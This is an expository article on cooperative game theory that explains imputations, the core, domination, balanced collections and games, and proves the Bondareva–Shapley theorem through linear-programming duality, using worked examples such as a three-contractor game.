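# Balanced games and the Bondareva–Shapley theorem: when a cooperative game has a nonempty core

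## Cooperative games, imputations and the core

Cooperative game theory studies how people or firms can divide the money they earn by working together. A cooperative game lists what every possible group could earn, and a solution is a rule for dividing the total. The core, one of the oldest solutions, consists of the divisions under which no group receives less than it could earn by itself. The core is large in some games and empty in others. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives the exact condition under which it is nonempty. Olga Bondareva published the theorem in Russian in 1963, and Lloyd Shapley independently published it in 1967. Researchers still extend it to new settings. For example, *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) connects it to the pricing of financial assets.

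### Games and payoff vectors

A cooperative game is a pair (N, v), where N is a finite set of n players and v is a function that gives each set S of players a number v(S), with v(∅) = 0. Any nonempty set of players is a coalition, and N is the grand coalition. The worth of a coalition S is v(S), the amount its members can earn without help from anyone outside.

A single number can describe what a coalition can achieve only because the players earn money and can pass it to one another. Shapley and Shubik's RAND Corporation memorandum *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition* (1963) explains that this treats all players as if they valued money equally, so that an extra dollar means as much to a rich player as to a poor one. Game theorists call this assumption transferable utility.

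For example, a game might have three building contractors as its players. None of them can do a job alone, so v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0. Contractors 1 and 2 can earn 80 together, written v(12) = 80, and similarly v(13) = 60 and v(23) = 40. We will consider different values of v(N), the worth of all three together, because the core depends heavily on it.

Most applications assume that a game is superadditive, meaning that v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever the coalitions S and T have no member in common. Merging then never lowers their total worth. The usual justification is that two groups who join forces could still work separately and pool the proceeds. The assumption can fail when a larger group has extra costs, such as the expense of coordinating many people. In the contractors' game, the strictest condition comes from merging the pair 12 with player 3, which requires v(N) ≥ 80 + 0. The game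 is therefore superadditive when v(N) = 85 but not when v(N) = 70.

A payoff vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists one payment per player, and x(S) is the sum that the members of S receive. If x = (50, 30, 20), then x(12) = 80. *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability* (Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter, 2023) gives the standard conditions on such a vector. A payoff vector is efficient if x(N) = v(N), meaning the payments add up to exactly what the grand coalition earns. The vector (50, 30, 20) is efficient when v(N) = 100, but when v(N) = 90 the payments total 10 too much. A payoff vector is individually rational if xᵢ ≥ v({i}) for every player i. With v(N) = 100 and v({2}) = 0, the vector (110, −10, 0) is efficient but not individually rational, because player 2 would get more alone.

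An imputation is a payoff vector x that is efficient, meaning the payments xᵢ sum to v(N), and individually rational, meaning each xᵢ is at least v({i}). Imputations exist exactly when v(N) is at least the sum of the single players' worths v({i}). The condition is necessary because summing the inequalities xᵢ ≥ v({i}) over all players gives it. It is sufficient because paying each player v({i}) and splitting the remainder equally produces an imputation. Every superadditive game therefore has an imputation, but a game in which two players earn 5 each alone and 8 together has none.

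### The core

Individual rationality protects single players only. When v(N) = 100, the vector (100, 0, 0) is an imputation of the contractors' game, yet players 2 and 3 receive nothing while they could earn 40 by leaving together. Coalitional rationality extends the protection to every group: x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. The core is the set of efficient payoff vectors that satisfy it,

C(N, v) = { x : x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S }.

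A single player is also a coalition, so every core vector is individually rational and hence an imputation. The converse is false, since (100, 0, 0) is an imputation outside the core. The definition of the core imposes one linear inequality per coalition, which makes 7 for three players, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

In a two-player game, the only coalitions are the two single players and the grand coalition, so the core is the whole set of imputations. If one player earns 30 alone, the other earns 20, and together they earn 70, the core runs from (30, 40) to (50, 20). Dehez and Pacini (2024) observe in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* that a two-player game has a nonempty core if and only if it is superadditive. Three is the smallest number of players for which a superadditive game can have an empty core.

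The contractors' game shows how this happens. Because the payments add up to v(N), a lower limit on what two players receive is an upper limit on what the third receives. Players 1 and 2 must get at least 80 between them, so player 3 can get at most v(N) − 80. In general,

xᵢ ≤ v(N) − v(the other two).

The core therefore consists of the nonnegative payments that add up to v(N) and respect three ceilings.

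| v(N) | Ceiling for player 1 | Ceiling for player 2 | Ceiling for player 3 | Sum of ceilings | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 | triangle with corners (60, 40, 0), (60, 20, 20), (40, 40, 20) |
| 90 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 90 | the single point (50, 30, 10) |
| 85 | 45 | 25 | 5 | 75 | empty |

When v(N) = 100, the ceilings add up to 120, which is 20 more than the contractors have to share. The core vectors are the divisions obtained by subtracting a total of 20 from the ceilings, in any proportion. Subtracting it all from player 3's ceiling gives (60, 40, 0), from player 2's gives (60, 20, 20), and from player 1's gives (40, 40, 20). The core is the triangle with these three corners. For example, (55, 30, 15) is in the core because it gives the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} totals of 85, 70 and 45, and they could earn only 80, 60 and 40 on their own.

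At the corner (60, 40, 0) player 3 receives nothing, the minimum that individual rationality allows. For larger values of v(N), this minimum cuts the corner off. When v(N) = 120, the core has the four corners (20, 60, 40), (80, 0, 40), (80, 40, 0) and (60, 60, 0).

When v(N) = 90, the ceilings add up to exactly 90, so every player must receive their full ceiling and the core contains only (50, 30, 10). When v(N) = 85, the ceilings add up to 75. Ten units are left over, and any player who took some of them would leave the other two with less than they could earn as a pair. The core is therefore empty, although the game is superadditive and any three nonnegative payments that add up to 85 form an imputation. Since the ceilings sum to 3v(N) − 180, the core is nonempty exactly when v(N) is at least 90, which is half of 80 + 60 + 40. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem explains the factor of one half.

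The assumption that the contractors earn zero alone is not essential. If player i can earn cᵢ alone, subtracting cᵢ from the worth of every coalition that contains i shifts the core by the same amounts. However, the individual worths do affect whether the ceilings are high enough. In an example from Dehez and Pacini, the players earn 25, 15 and 20 alone, and the pairs 12, 13 and 23 earn 40, 69 and 66. The ceilings sum to at least v(N) once v(N) reaches 87.5, but the core is nonempty only if v(N) is at least 91, because player 1 has a ceiling of v(N) − 66 and will not accept less than 25. At v(N) = 91, player 1 receives exactly 25, and the core is the segment from (25, 15, 51) to (25, 22, 44).

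### Domination

The core has two standard descriptions, one using the inequalities and an older one that compares imputations with each other. An imputation x dominates an imputation y through a coalition S if xᵢ > yᵢ for every member i of S and x(S) ≤ v(S). This means that every member of S prefers x to y, and S can give its members their payoffs under x without anyone else's help. An imputation is undominated if no other imputation dominates it.

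Domination can be cyclic, as the contractors' game with v(N) = 85 shows. Players 1 and 3 both prefer (52, 25, 8) to (50, 30, 5), and it pays them 60 in total, exactly what they can earn as a pair. Players 2 and 3 both prefer (45, 28, 12) to (52, 25, 8), and it pays them the 40 they can earn as a pair. Players 1 and 2 both prefer the original (50, 30, 5) to (45, 28, 12), and it pays them the 80 they can earn as a pair.

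A core vector cannot be dominated. Suppose x is in the core and y dominates it through S. Every member of S gets more under y, so y(S) > x(S). Domination also requires that v(S) ≥ y(S), so v(S) > x(S), which contradicts coalitional rationality.

In a superadditive game the converse also holds, so the core is exactly the set of undominated imputations. Let x be an imputation outside the core. Then some coalition S receives less than its worth, and S is not the grand coalition because x is efficient. We construct an imputation y that dominates x as follows.

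1. Give each member of S the payment under x plus an equal share of the shortfall v(S) − x(S). The members of S now receive v(S) in total, and each gets more than before.
2. Give each player outside S at least what that player earns alone. The sum available for the outsiders is v(N) − v(S), and superadditivity guarantees that it covers their individual worths.
3. Share whatever still remains equally among the outsiders.

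The vector y is an imputation and it dominates x through S, so x was not undominated.

Step 2 needs superadditivity, which fails in the three-player game with v(12) = 2, v(N) = 1 and every other worth 0. The core is empty, because players 1 and 2 would have to receive at least 2 out of a total of 1 while player 3 receives at least 0. Consider the imputation (a, 1 − a, 0), for any a between 0 and 1. Players 1 and 2 already receive the whole total, so giving both of them more would require a negative payment to player 3, which an imputation does not allow. No other coalition can pay all its members more, since the grand coalition already distributes its full worth and the rest have worth 0. Hence (a, 1 − a, 0) is undominated. Any imputation that pays player 3 a positive amount is dominated, since players 1 and 2 could split that amount between them. The undominated imputations therefore form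 a segment, even though the core is empty.

Llerena and Rafels, in *The set of undominated imputations and the core*, call the set of undominated imputations the D-core to distinguish it from the core. The difference between the two sets disappears if we compare all efficient payoff vectors, or pre-imputations, including those that give a player less than that player earns alone. In the example, (a + ½, 1½ − a, −1) is such a vector and dominates (a, 1 − a, 0). The undominated vectors are then the core in every game, superadditive or not.

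Llerena and Rafels also report two results relating the D-core to the core. Rafels and Tijs proved in 1997 that the two coincide whenever v(S) plus the individual worths of the players outside S never exceeds v(N). Step 2 uses only this condition, which is weaker than superadditivity. For example, the four-player game with v(12) = v(34) = 2, v(N) = 3 and all other worths 0 satisfies it but is not superadditive, since the two pairs are worth 4 apart and 3 together. The second result, which Chang extended in 2000 to every game that has an imputation, is that the D-core is the core of a modified game, in which each coalition S has either its old worth or v(N) minus the individual worths of the players outside S, whichever is smaller. For the game with v(12) = 2, this lowers v(12) to 1, and the core of the modified game is the segment found above.

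A game in Kikuta's *A property of the undominated core for TU games* shows that a small change in one coalition's worth can make the core differ from the set of undominated imputations. The single players are worth 0, v(N) = 5, v(12) = 2, v(13) = 3 and v(23) = 5. The players' ceilings, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), are 0, 2 and 3, and the core is the single point (0, 2, 3). If v(23) rises to 6, the core is empty, because player 1 would get at most −1, less than the 0 player 1 can get alone. The modified game caps v(23) at 5, so it does not change, and (0, 2, 3) is still the only undominated imputation.

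Some reference works do not distinguish the core defined by domination from the core defined by inequalities. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry "Core in the theory of games" defines the core as the set of undominated imputations and equates it with the solutions of the inequalities, without requiring anything of the game. This is correct if games are superadditive by definition, as they are for Shapley and Shubik, who also define the core by domination. Later authors, including Laplace Mermoud and colleagues, allow any function v with v(∅) = 0 and define the core by the inequalities. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem needs the inequality definition to cover all such games.

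### Where the core came from

Economists had the idea of the core before game theorists did. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth studied two traders, each of whom starts with a stock of one good and wants some of the other's. His contract curve, as Shapley and Shubik describe it, consists of the trades after which neither trader can gain more without a loss to the other, and which leave neither trader worse off than refusing to trade. These two requirements correspond to efficiency and individual rationality, which are enough to define the core when there are only two traders.

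The core grew out of a different solution concept, the stable set, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed when they founded the theory of cooperative games in the 1940s. No imputation in a stable set dominates another, and every imputation outside the set is dominated by one inside it. Every stable set contains the core, because core imputations are undominated. The core need not be a stable set itself. For example, in the contractors' game with v(N) = 90, the core vector (50, 30, 10) does not dominate (40, 35, 15), since only player 1 would gain.

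A stable set can exist even when the core is empty. Shapley and Shubik give the example of three players who earn 0 alone, 3 in any pair and 3 all together. The imputations (1.5, 1.5, 0), (1.5, 0, 1.5) and (0, 1.5, 1.5) form a stable set, because any other imputation gives two players less than 1.5 each. The core is empty because these three imputations dominate all the others and are themselves dominated. For example, player 3, who gets nothing under (1.5, 1.5, 0), can offer player 1 more than 1.5 to form a pair. Shapley and Shubik then change only the worth of a pair. When a pair is worth 0, the core contains every imputation; when it is worth 1, the core is a hexagon; and when it is worth 2, the core is the single point (1, 1, 1).

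Donald Gillies was the first to work with the core as a mathematical object. He studied the properties of stable sets, including their intersection, in his 1953 Princeton thesis, and arrived at the core through domination. In *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* (1992), a memoir of his student years, Shubik says he believes that Shapley named the set of undominated imputations the core. Shubik had also thought that Shapley proposed it as a solution in its own right, but Shapley traced the proposal to their conversations, in which Shubik had remarked that the idea was already in Edgeworth. At first they discussed two traders and could not tell the core from a stable set, because the two are identical in that case. They saw the difference when they considered two traders on each side. Shubik dates the recognition of the core as a separate solution to some time between 1952 and 1959.

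Shubik wrote the memoir from memory, though he checked it against diaries and with Shapley, and his account explains why citations vary. Llerena and Rafels, like Kikuta, credit a chapter that Gillies published in 1959. Dehez and Pacini trace the notion to the 1953 thesis and credit Shapley's 1955 RAND paper on markets as cooperative games with establishing it as a solution. *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* cites both Shapley's 1955 paper and Gillies's 1959 chapter. The dates are compatible if Gillies defined the set and Shapley made it a solution.

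Stable sets fell out of favour partly because they are hard to work with. A game can have many of them, and in 1968 William Lucas published a game with none, although von Neumann had expected every game to have one. The core can also be empty, but a finite list of linear inequalities determines whether it is. The Princeton seminar in Shubik's time covered game theory together with linear programming, then a new field, which studies how to maximise a quantity subject to such inequalities. Bondareva applied linear programming to the core in 1963.

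## Balanced collections and balanced games

The core of the contractors' game is nonempty exactly when v(N) is at least half of v(12) + v(13) + v(23). The factor is one half because each contractor belongs to two of the three pairs, so giving each pair a weight of one half counts each contractor once, as in v(N). Balanced collections extend this weighting to any number of players and to coalitions of any size.

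### Balancing weights

A collection B of coalitions is balanced if its coalitions have positive weights λ_S such that, for every player i,

Σ λ_S = 1, where the sum runs over the coalitions S in B that contain i.

The numbers λ_S are balancing weights. Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, coined the term "balanced" for such collections.

The simplest balanced collections are partitions, which divide the players into groups that do not overlap. In {12, 3} every player belongs to exactly one coalition, so both weights are 1. The collection {N} is a partition with one group. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, describe balanced collections as generalised partitions in which coalitions may overlap as long as the weights compensate.

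In {12, 13, 23} the coalitions do overlap, and each has weight ½. Player 1 gets ½ from 12 and ½ from 13, player 2 gets ½ from 12 and ½ from 23, and player 3 gets ½ from 13 and ½ from 23. With four players, {12, 13, 14, 234} is balanced, but its weights are unequal:

| Coalition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, weight 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 13, weight 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
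| 14, weight 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 234, weight 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights themselves add up to 5/3. Only each player's total has to be 1.

The collection {12, 13} is not balanced. Its weights would have to satisfy three equations:

- player 1: λ₁₂ + λ₁₃ = 1
- player 2: λ₁₂ = 1
- player 3: λ₁₃ = 1

The last two equations give λ₁₂ + λ₁₃ = 2, which contradicts the first. Adding the coalition {1} makes the equations solvable, but the solution gives {1} the weight −1, so {1, 12, 13} is not balanced either. Adding {2} and {3} instead gives a balanced collection, with all four weights equal to ½.

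If a balanced collection does not contain N, replacing each coalition by its complement, the players outside it, gives another balanced collection. Let Λ be the sum of the weights λ_S. The coalitions that contain player i have total weight 1, so those without i have total weight Λ − 1. The complements are therefore balanced with weights λ_S/(Λ − 1). For the partition {1, 2, 3}, Λ is 3, and the complements are the three pairs, each with weight ½. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues call the complements of a partition an anti-partition. For {12, 13, 14, 234}, Λ − 1 is 2/3, and the complements form {34, 24, 23, 1} with weights ½, ½, ½ and 1.

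Some authors allow weights of zero, including Shapley (1972) in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, which notes that this differs from his original definition. Under the later definition, adding coalitions to a balanced collection always leaves it balanced, since the new ones can have weight zero. This can fail under the original definition, which requires positive weights. For example, {12, 3} is balanced but {12, 3, 13} is not, because the condition for player 2 gives λ₁₂ = 1 and the condition for player 1 then gives λ₁₃ = 0. Both definitions lead to the same condition for a nonempty core, since a coalition with weight zero adds nothing to a balanced sum.

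### Weights as shares of time

Balancing weights can be interpreted as shares of time. Each player has one unit of time, and λ_S is the share of it during which coalition S is active. Shapley and Shubik imagine each coalition having an activity that earns v(S) if its members take part fully, and λ_S v(S) if each devotes a fraction λ_S of their time to it. They credit the essence of this model to private correspondence with D. Cantor and M. Maschler in 1962. In *On the formation of steady coalitions*, Laplace Mermoud (2024) states the interpretation as two conditions, that the members of a coalition all spend the same time in it and that each player is active for exactly one unit of time.

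In the contractors' game, each contractor can spend half the time working with each of the other two. The pairs then earn 40, 30 and 20, or 90 in total. If v(N) = 85, the contractors earn more this way than by all working together.

The contractors could not follow this arrangement in one unit of time, however. Any two pairs share a contractor, so only one pair can work at any moment, and three pairs working for half a unit each need 1.5 units. Gonzalez and Grabisch (2013), in *Multicoalitional solutions*, study how long such schedules must last. One of their examples has five players in a ring, with the pairs 12, 23, 34, 45 and 15 active for half a unit each. At most two of these pairs can work at once, so the 2.5 units of work take at least 1.25 units of time, and they construct a timetable that takes exactly that long. They also prove that a timetable lasts one unit only if the active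 coalitions partition N at every moment.

Gonzalez and Grabisch object to the first of the two conditions as well. If player i wants to work half the time with player j, it is hard to see why j should have to spend half the time with i. The interpretation also assumes that a coalition active for half the time earns half its worth, which would be false for contractors who are paid only when a house is finished.

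These objections do not affect the use of balanced collections to test for a nonempty core. The test uses the weights only to scale the coalitions' worths, and the weights of the coalitions containing each player sum to one. It does not require players to divide their time among coalitions.

### The geometry of balanced collections

Each coalition S corresponds to a vector e_S with a 1 for every member and a 0 for everyone else. With three players, e₁₂ = (1, 1, 0) and e_N = (1, 1, 1). The balancing condition then becomes one equation,

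Σ λ_S e_S = e_N.

For a collection of coalitions S, the sums of the vectors e_S with nonnegative coefficients form a cone. The sums with strictly positive coefficients form its relative interior, which is the cone without its outer boundary. The collection is therefore balanced exactly when the all-ones vector e_N lies in this relative interior.

The cone of {12, 13} is a flat wedge consisting of the vectors (a + b, a, b), where a and b are nonnegative. The first coordinate always equals the sum of the other two, so (1, 1, 1) is not in the cone. The cone of {12, 3, 13} contains (1, 1, 1), but on its boundary, in the face that 12 and 3 span. The collection is therefore balanced only if zero weights are allowed.

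Shapley (1972) uses a different picture, in which three players are the corners of a triangle and each coalition is the centre of gravity of its members. Pairs are then the midpoints of the sides, and N is the centre of the triangle. A collection is balanced, with zero weights allowed, if the centre lies in the convex hull of the coalitions' points, the smallest convex region containing them. The three pairs are balanced because their midpoints form a triangle around the centre, but two pairs are not, because the segment between their midpoints misses it. With four players the figure is a tetrahedron. The collection {12, 13, 14, 234} is balanced because the centre of the tetrahedron is halfway between the centre of the face 234 and the average of the midpoints of the three edges that meet at player 1.

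Bludov and Zuev (2025), in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, treat the vectors e_S as corners of a cube and consider the diagonal from the origin to e_N. A collection is balanced if the relative interior of the convex hull of its corners meets this diagonal somewhere other than the origin. For example, the triangle with corners (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) crosses the diagonal at (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Each coordinate of the crossing point is 1 divided by the sum of the weights, here 3/2.

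### The sign test

Laplace Mermoud and colleagues also give a test for balancedness that does not use weights, taken from *Orderings, excess functions, and the nucleolus* (Derks and Peters, 1998). Let y be a list of gains and losses, one per player, that add up to zero. The list describes a transfer of money among the players, and y(S) is the net gain of coalition S. A collection is balanced if and only if every such transfer either leaves every coalition in the collection with a net gain of zero, or makes at least one of them gain and at least one lose.

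Balanced collections pass the test because every player's weights add up to 1. This gives

Σ λ_S y(S) = Σ yᵢ = 0,

where the first sum runs over the coalitions and the second over the players. Positive weights cannot make the first sum zero if some of the numbers y(S) are positive and none are negative. The converse, that every collection passing the test has balancing weights, follows from a standard theorem on linear inequalities, Stiemke's lemma.

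The collection {12, 13} is not balanced, because the transfer (2, −1, −1) gives both coalitions a net gain of 1. The same transfer gives the three pairs 12, 13 and 23 net gains of 1, 1 and −2, so one pair loses, as the test requires of a balanced collection. With any number of players, a collection other than {N} cannot be balanced if one player belongs to all of its coalitions. Taking 1 from each of the other players and giving the total to that player benefits every coalition in the collection except N.

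*Attraction of the core and the cohesion flow* (2025) contains a closely related criterion. Each member of a coalition S receives 1, and all n players share the cost equally. This transfer gives each member 1 − |S|/n and takes |S|/n from each outsider, where |S| is the number of members. A collection is balanced if and only if the transfers for its coalitions can be multiplied by positive numbers so that they add up to zero. For the three pairs, the transfers are (⅓, ⅓, −⅔), (⅓, −⅔, ⅓) and (−⅔, ⅓, ⅓), which already add up to zero.

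The test must allow for coalitions whose net gain is zero. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues conclude from this test that a collection is not balanced exactly when some transfer gives all its coalitions a strictly positive gain, but {12, 3, 13} is a counterexample. This collection is not balanced, because the transfer (1, −1, 0) gives 13 a gain of 1 and gives 12 and 3 a gain of zero. Yet no transfer can benefit all three coalitions, since player 3 loses whatever 12 gains. The conclusion is correct if "not balanced" means that the collection contains no balanced collection, which is how *Attraction of the core and the cohesion flow* defines "unbalanced".

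### Multiplicities, hypergraphs and matchings

Multiplying the weights by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers. Shapley called the denominator the depth of the collection and the whole numbers the multiplicities of its coalitions. The three pairs have depth 2 and multiplicity 1 each. The collection {12, 13, 14, 234} has depth 3, and its multiplicities are 1, 1, 1 and 2. If we list each coalition as many times as its multiplicity, every player appears in the list as many times as the depth. In the second collection, for example, player 2 appears three times, once in 12 and once in each of the two copies of 234. Kikuta (1990), in *Remarks on Specified Strong ε-Cores of Games*, defines the depth as the least common denominator, so the depth is unique when the weights are unique.

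In combinatorics, these lists are regular hypergraphs. A hypergraph generalises a graph by letting an edge join any number of nodes, and it is regular if every node lies on the same number of edges. Here the players are the nodes and the coalitions in the balanced collection are the edges, which may be repeated. Doubling the multiplicity of every edge gives a different hypergraph but the same balancing weights.

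Balancing weights are also perfect fractional matchings. A perfect matching is a set of edges that covers every node exactly once, so in a hypergraph of coalitions it is a partition of the players. A perfect fractional matching can use part of an edge, as long as the parts at each node add up to 1. A triangle has no perfect matching, because one edge leaves a node uncovered and any two edges share a node, but taking half of every edge gives a perfect fractional matching. In information theory, *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) calls these weights a "fractional partition".

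### Balanced games

For a balanced collection B with balancing weights λ_S, the balanced sum is Σ λ_S v(S). A game is balanced if no balanced sum exceeds v(N):

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced collection B and all its balancing weights.

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that a game has a nonempty core if and only if it is balanced. In a balanced game, players who each have one unit of time cannot earn more by dividing it among coalitions than by all working together for the whole unit. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024) expresses this condition by saying that {N} is among the most efficient balanced collections.

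The definition covers every set of balancing weights because a collection can have more than one. In {1, 2, 3, 12}, the coalition 12 can have any weight t between 0 and 1, with weight 1 − t for players 1 and 2 and weight 1 for player 3. The balanced sum is then a weighted average of the sums for the partitions {12, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, so it cannot exceed v(N) unless one of those two does. Similar reductions leave only five inequalities to check for three players. The table gives the lowest v(N) that each inequality allows in the contractors' game and in the Dehez and Pacini example, where players 1, 2 and 3 earn 25, 15 and 20 alone and the pairs 12, 13 and 23 earn 40, 69 and 66.

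| Balanced collection | Balanced sum | Contractors | Dehez and Pacini |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | v(1) + v(2) + v(3) | 0 | 60 |
| {12, 3} | v(12) + v(3) | 80 | 60 |
| {13, 2} | v(13) + v(2) | 60 | 84 |
| {23, 1} | v(23) + v(1) | 40 | 91 |
| {12, 13, 23} | ½v(12) + ½v(13) + ½v(23) | 90 | 87.5 |

The first inequality requires the players to earn at least as much together as the total they would earn alone, which is also the condition for an imputation to exist. The next three require N to earn at least as much as a pair and the remaining player working separately. The last requires N to earn at least as much as the three pairs, each working half time. The largest number in each column is the smallest v(N) for which the core is nonempty. In the contractors' game, that number comes from the overlapping pairs, while in the other game it comes from a partition, because player 1 earns so much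 alone.

For larger collections, the inequalities are easier to interpret after multiplying by the depth. For {12, 13, 14, 234} this gives

v(12) + v(13) + v(14) + 2v(234) ≤ 3v(N).

Both sides use each player three times, in five coalitions on the left and in three copies of N on the right. The inequality means that the three copies of N are together worth at least as much as the five coalitions. This interpretation does not require players to divide their time.

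### Balanced and superadditive games

Neither superadditivity nor balancedness implies the other. In a superadditive game, merging the groups of a partition one at a time never lowers their total worth, so every partition satisfies its inequality. Superadditivity does not guarantee the inequalities for balanced collections whose coalitions overlap. For example, the contractors' game with v(N) = 85 is superadditive but not balanced.

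Conversely, a balanced game need not be superadditive. Balancedness requires v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(N) when S and T partition the players, but it does not require v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) when S and T are disjoint and their union is smaller than N. Consider the three-player game with v(1) = v(2) = 1, v(N) = 5 and all other worths 0. It is not superadditive, because players 1 and 2 are worth 2 in total separately and 0 as a pair. To see that it is balanced, let t be the weight of N in a balanced collection, with t = 0 if N is not in it. The coalitions {1} and {2} then have weight at most 1 − t each, so the weighted sum of worths is at most 2(1 − t) + 5t, which never exceeds 5. The vector (2, 2, 1) is in the core, since it gives players 1 and 2 more than the 1 each is worth alone, and gives player 3 and every pair more than their worth of 0.

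Raising v(12) from 0 to 2 would not change the core here, because players 1 and 2 must each receive at least 1 anyway. The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* define the superadditive cover of a game, in which each coalition is worth the most that its members can earn by splitting into separate groups. In the example, the cover raises v(12) from 0 to 2 and both v(13) and v(23) from 0 to 1, and leaves the other worths unchanged. The notes include a 1974 theorem of Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze which implies that a game with a nonempty core has the same core as its superadditive cover, so any balanced game can be replaced by a superadditive one without changing the core.

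## The Bondareva–Shapley theorem and its proof

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem holds for every game with finitely many players. The game need not be superadditive, and worths may be negative.

**Theorem.** The core of (N, v) is nonempty exactly when the game is balanced, meaning that no balanced sum exceeds v(N).

In *On Market Games*, Shapley and Shubik write that a game "has a core" if and only if it is balanced, where "has a core" means that the core is nonempty. Their introduction describes a balanced game as one that has a core, while their formal definition uses the inequalities. By the theorem, the two descriptions are equivalent.

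### A game with a nonempty core is balanced

This direction takes one line. Let x be a core vector and let λ_S be the balancing weights of any balanced collection. Then

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ Σ λ_S x(S) = x(N) = v(N).

The inequality holds because every coalition receives at least its worth under x and the weights are positive. In the sum Σ λ_S x(S), the payoff xᵢ appears once for every coalition that contains player i, multiplied by that coalition's weight. These weights add up to 1, so the sum is x(N). The last equality holds because x is efficient.

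For example, when v(N) = 100 in the contractors' game, the core vector (55, 30, 15) pays the three pairs 85, 70 and 45. Half of these payments add up to 100, which equals v(N), while half of the pairs' worths add up to 90.

### Linear programs and duality

The converse is harder because the proof must find a core vector given only that certain inequalities hold. Linear programming provides a way to do this. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to a list of linear inequalities or equations. A feasible solution is a choice of the variables that satisfies all of these constraints, and an optimal solution is a feasible solution that gives the sum its best possible value.

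The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* introduce duality with a small example. The task is to choose nonnegative numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ that maximise

8x₁ + 10x₂ + 5x₃

subject to

- (a) 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 7
- (b) x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2.

The choice (0, 1, 1) is feasible and has value 15, and (1, 1, 0) is feasible and has value 18. Trying more choices cannot show that 18 is the best possible, but combining the inequalities can. Adding (a) to six times (b) gives

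9x₁ + 10x₂ + 8x₃ ≤ 19.

Every coefficient on the left is at least as large as the corresponding coefficient in the sum being maximised, and the variables are not negative, so no feasible choice has a value above 19. Adding twice (a) to twice (b) gives

8x₁ + 10x₂ + 6x₃ ≤ 18,

so no feasible choice has a value above 18, and (1, 1, 0) is optimal.

The search for the best multipliers is also a linear program. It has one variable for each inequality of the original problem and minimizes the resulting limit. The original problem is called the primal program, and the search for multipliers is called its dual. Every feasible solution of the dual gives a limit on the value of the primal, as the multipliers 1 and 6 did. By the duality theorem, if both programs have feasible solutions, then both have optimal solutions, and the two optimal values are equal.

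### The least total that satisfies every coalition

For a game, the primal program is to find the smallest amount of money that could satisfy every coalition:

minimise x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The payments may be negative, and they do not have to add up to v(N). The optimal value is the least sufficient total.

To find the dual, give each coalition S a multiplier λ_S ≥ 0 and add up the inequalities:

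Σ λ_S x(S) ≥ Σ λ_S v(S).

On the left, the coefficient of xᵢ is the total weight of the coalitions that contain player i. If this total is 1 for every player, the left side is x(N), and the right side is a lower limit on the amount needed. The dual program is therefore

maximise Σ λ_S v(S) subject to Σ λ_S e_S = e_N and λ_S ≥ 0 for every coalition S,

where e_S is again the vector that marks the members of S. Its feasible solutions are the balancing weights, with weight zero for coalitions outside the collection. Its optimal value is the largest balanced sum.

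In the lecture notes' example, the combined coefficients only had to be large enough, because the variables could not be negative. Payments can be negative, so here the coefficients must match those in x(N) exactly. If player 1's weights added up to 0.9 and every other player's to 1, the combined inequality would give a lower limit on x(N) − 0.1x₁ but not on x(N), which could be as low as we like if x₁ were a large negative number. If player 1's weights added up to 1.1, a large positive x₁ would cause the same problem.

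In games with losses, it matters that the weights on the coalitions containing each player sum to exactly 1. *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025) gives an example in which three players lose 10, 15 and 20 alone, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} lose 22, 28 and 32, and v(N) = −35. The vector (−8, −12, −15) is in the core. If the weights could sum to less than 1, putting weight zero on every coalition would give a sum of 0, which exceeds −35, and the core would wrongly be judged empty. With exact weights, the largest balanced sum is −35, from weight 1 on N, and the largest without N is −41, from weight ½ on each pair.

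When no single player has a negative worth, the largest weighted sum of worths is the same whether each player's weights must add up to exactly 1 or may add up to less, because any unused weight can go to single players without lowering the sum. Schmeidler (1967), in *On Balanced Games with Infinitely Many Players*, assumes that worths are nonnegative, allows the weights to add up to less than 1, and remarks that requiring equality would give the same largest sum.

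### A balanced game has a nonempty core

The duality theorem now gives the converse in four steps.

1. Both programs have feasible solutions. For the primal, pay every player the largest worth of any coalition, or zero if all worths are negative. Every coalition then receives at least its worth. For the dual, give N weight 1 and every other coalition weight 0. By the duality theorem, both programs have optimal solutions, and the least sufficient total equals the largest balanced sum. Call this common value m.
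2. The value m is never below v(N), because x(N) ≥ v(N) is one of the primal's inequalities.
3. If the game is balanced, no balanced sum exceeds v(N), so m is at most v(N). Together with step 2, this gives m = v(N).
4. Let x be an optimal solution of the primal. It satisfies x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, and x(N) = m = v(N). Hence x is in the core.

The proof also shows that the core is nonempty exactly when m = v(N), since any core vector is a feasible solution of the primal with total v(N). Shapley and Shubik prove the condition in this form using a modified game, the cover, in which the worth of N is the largest balanced sum. They show that the original game has a nonempty core if and only if N has the same worth in both games.

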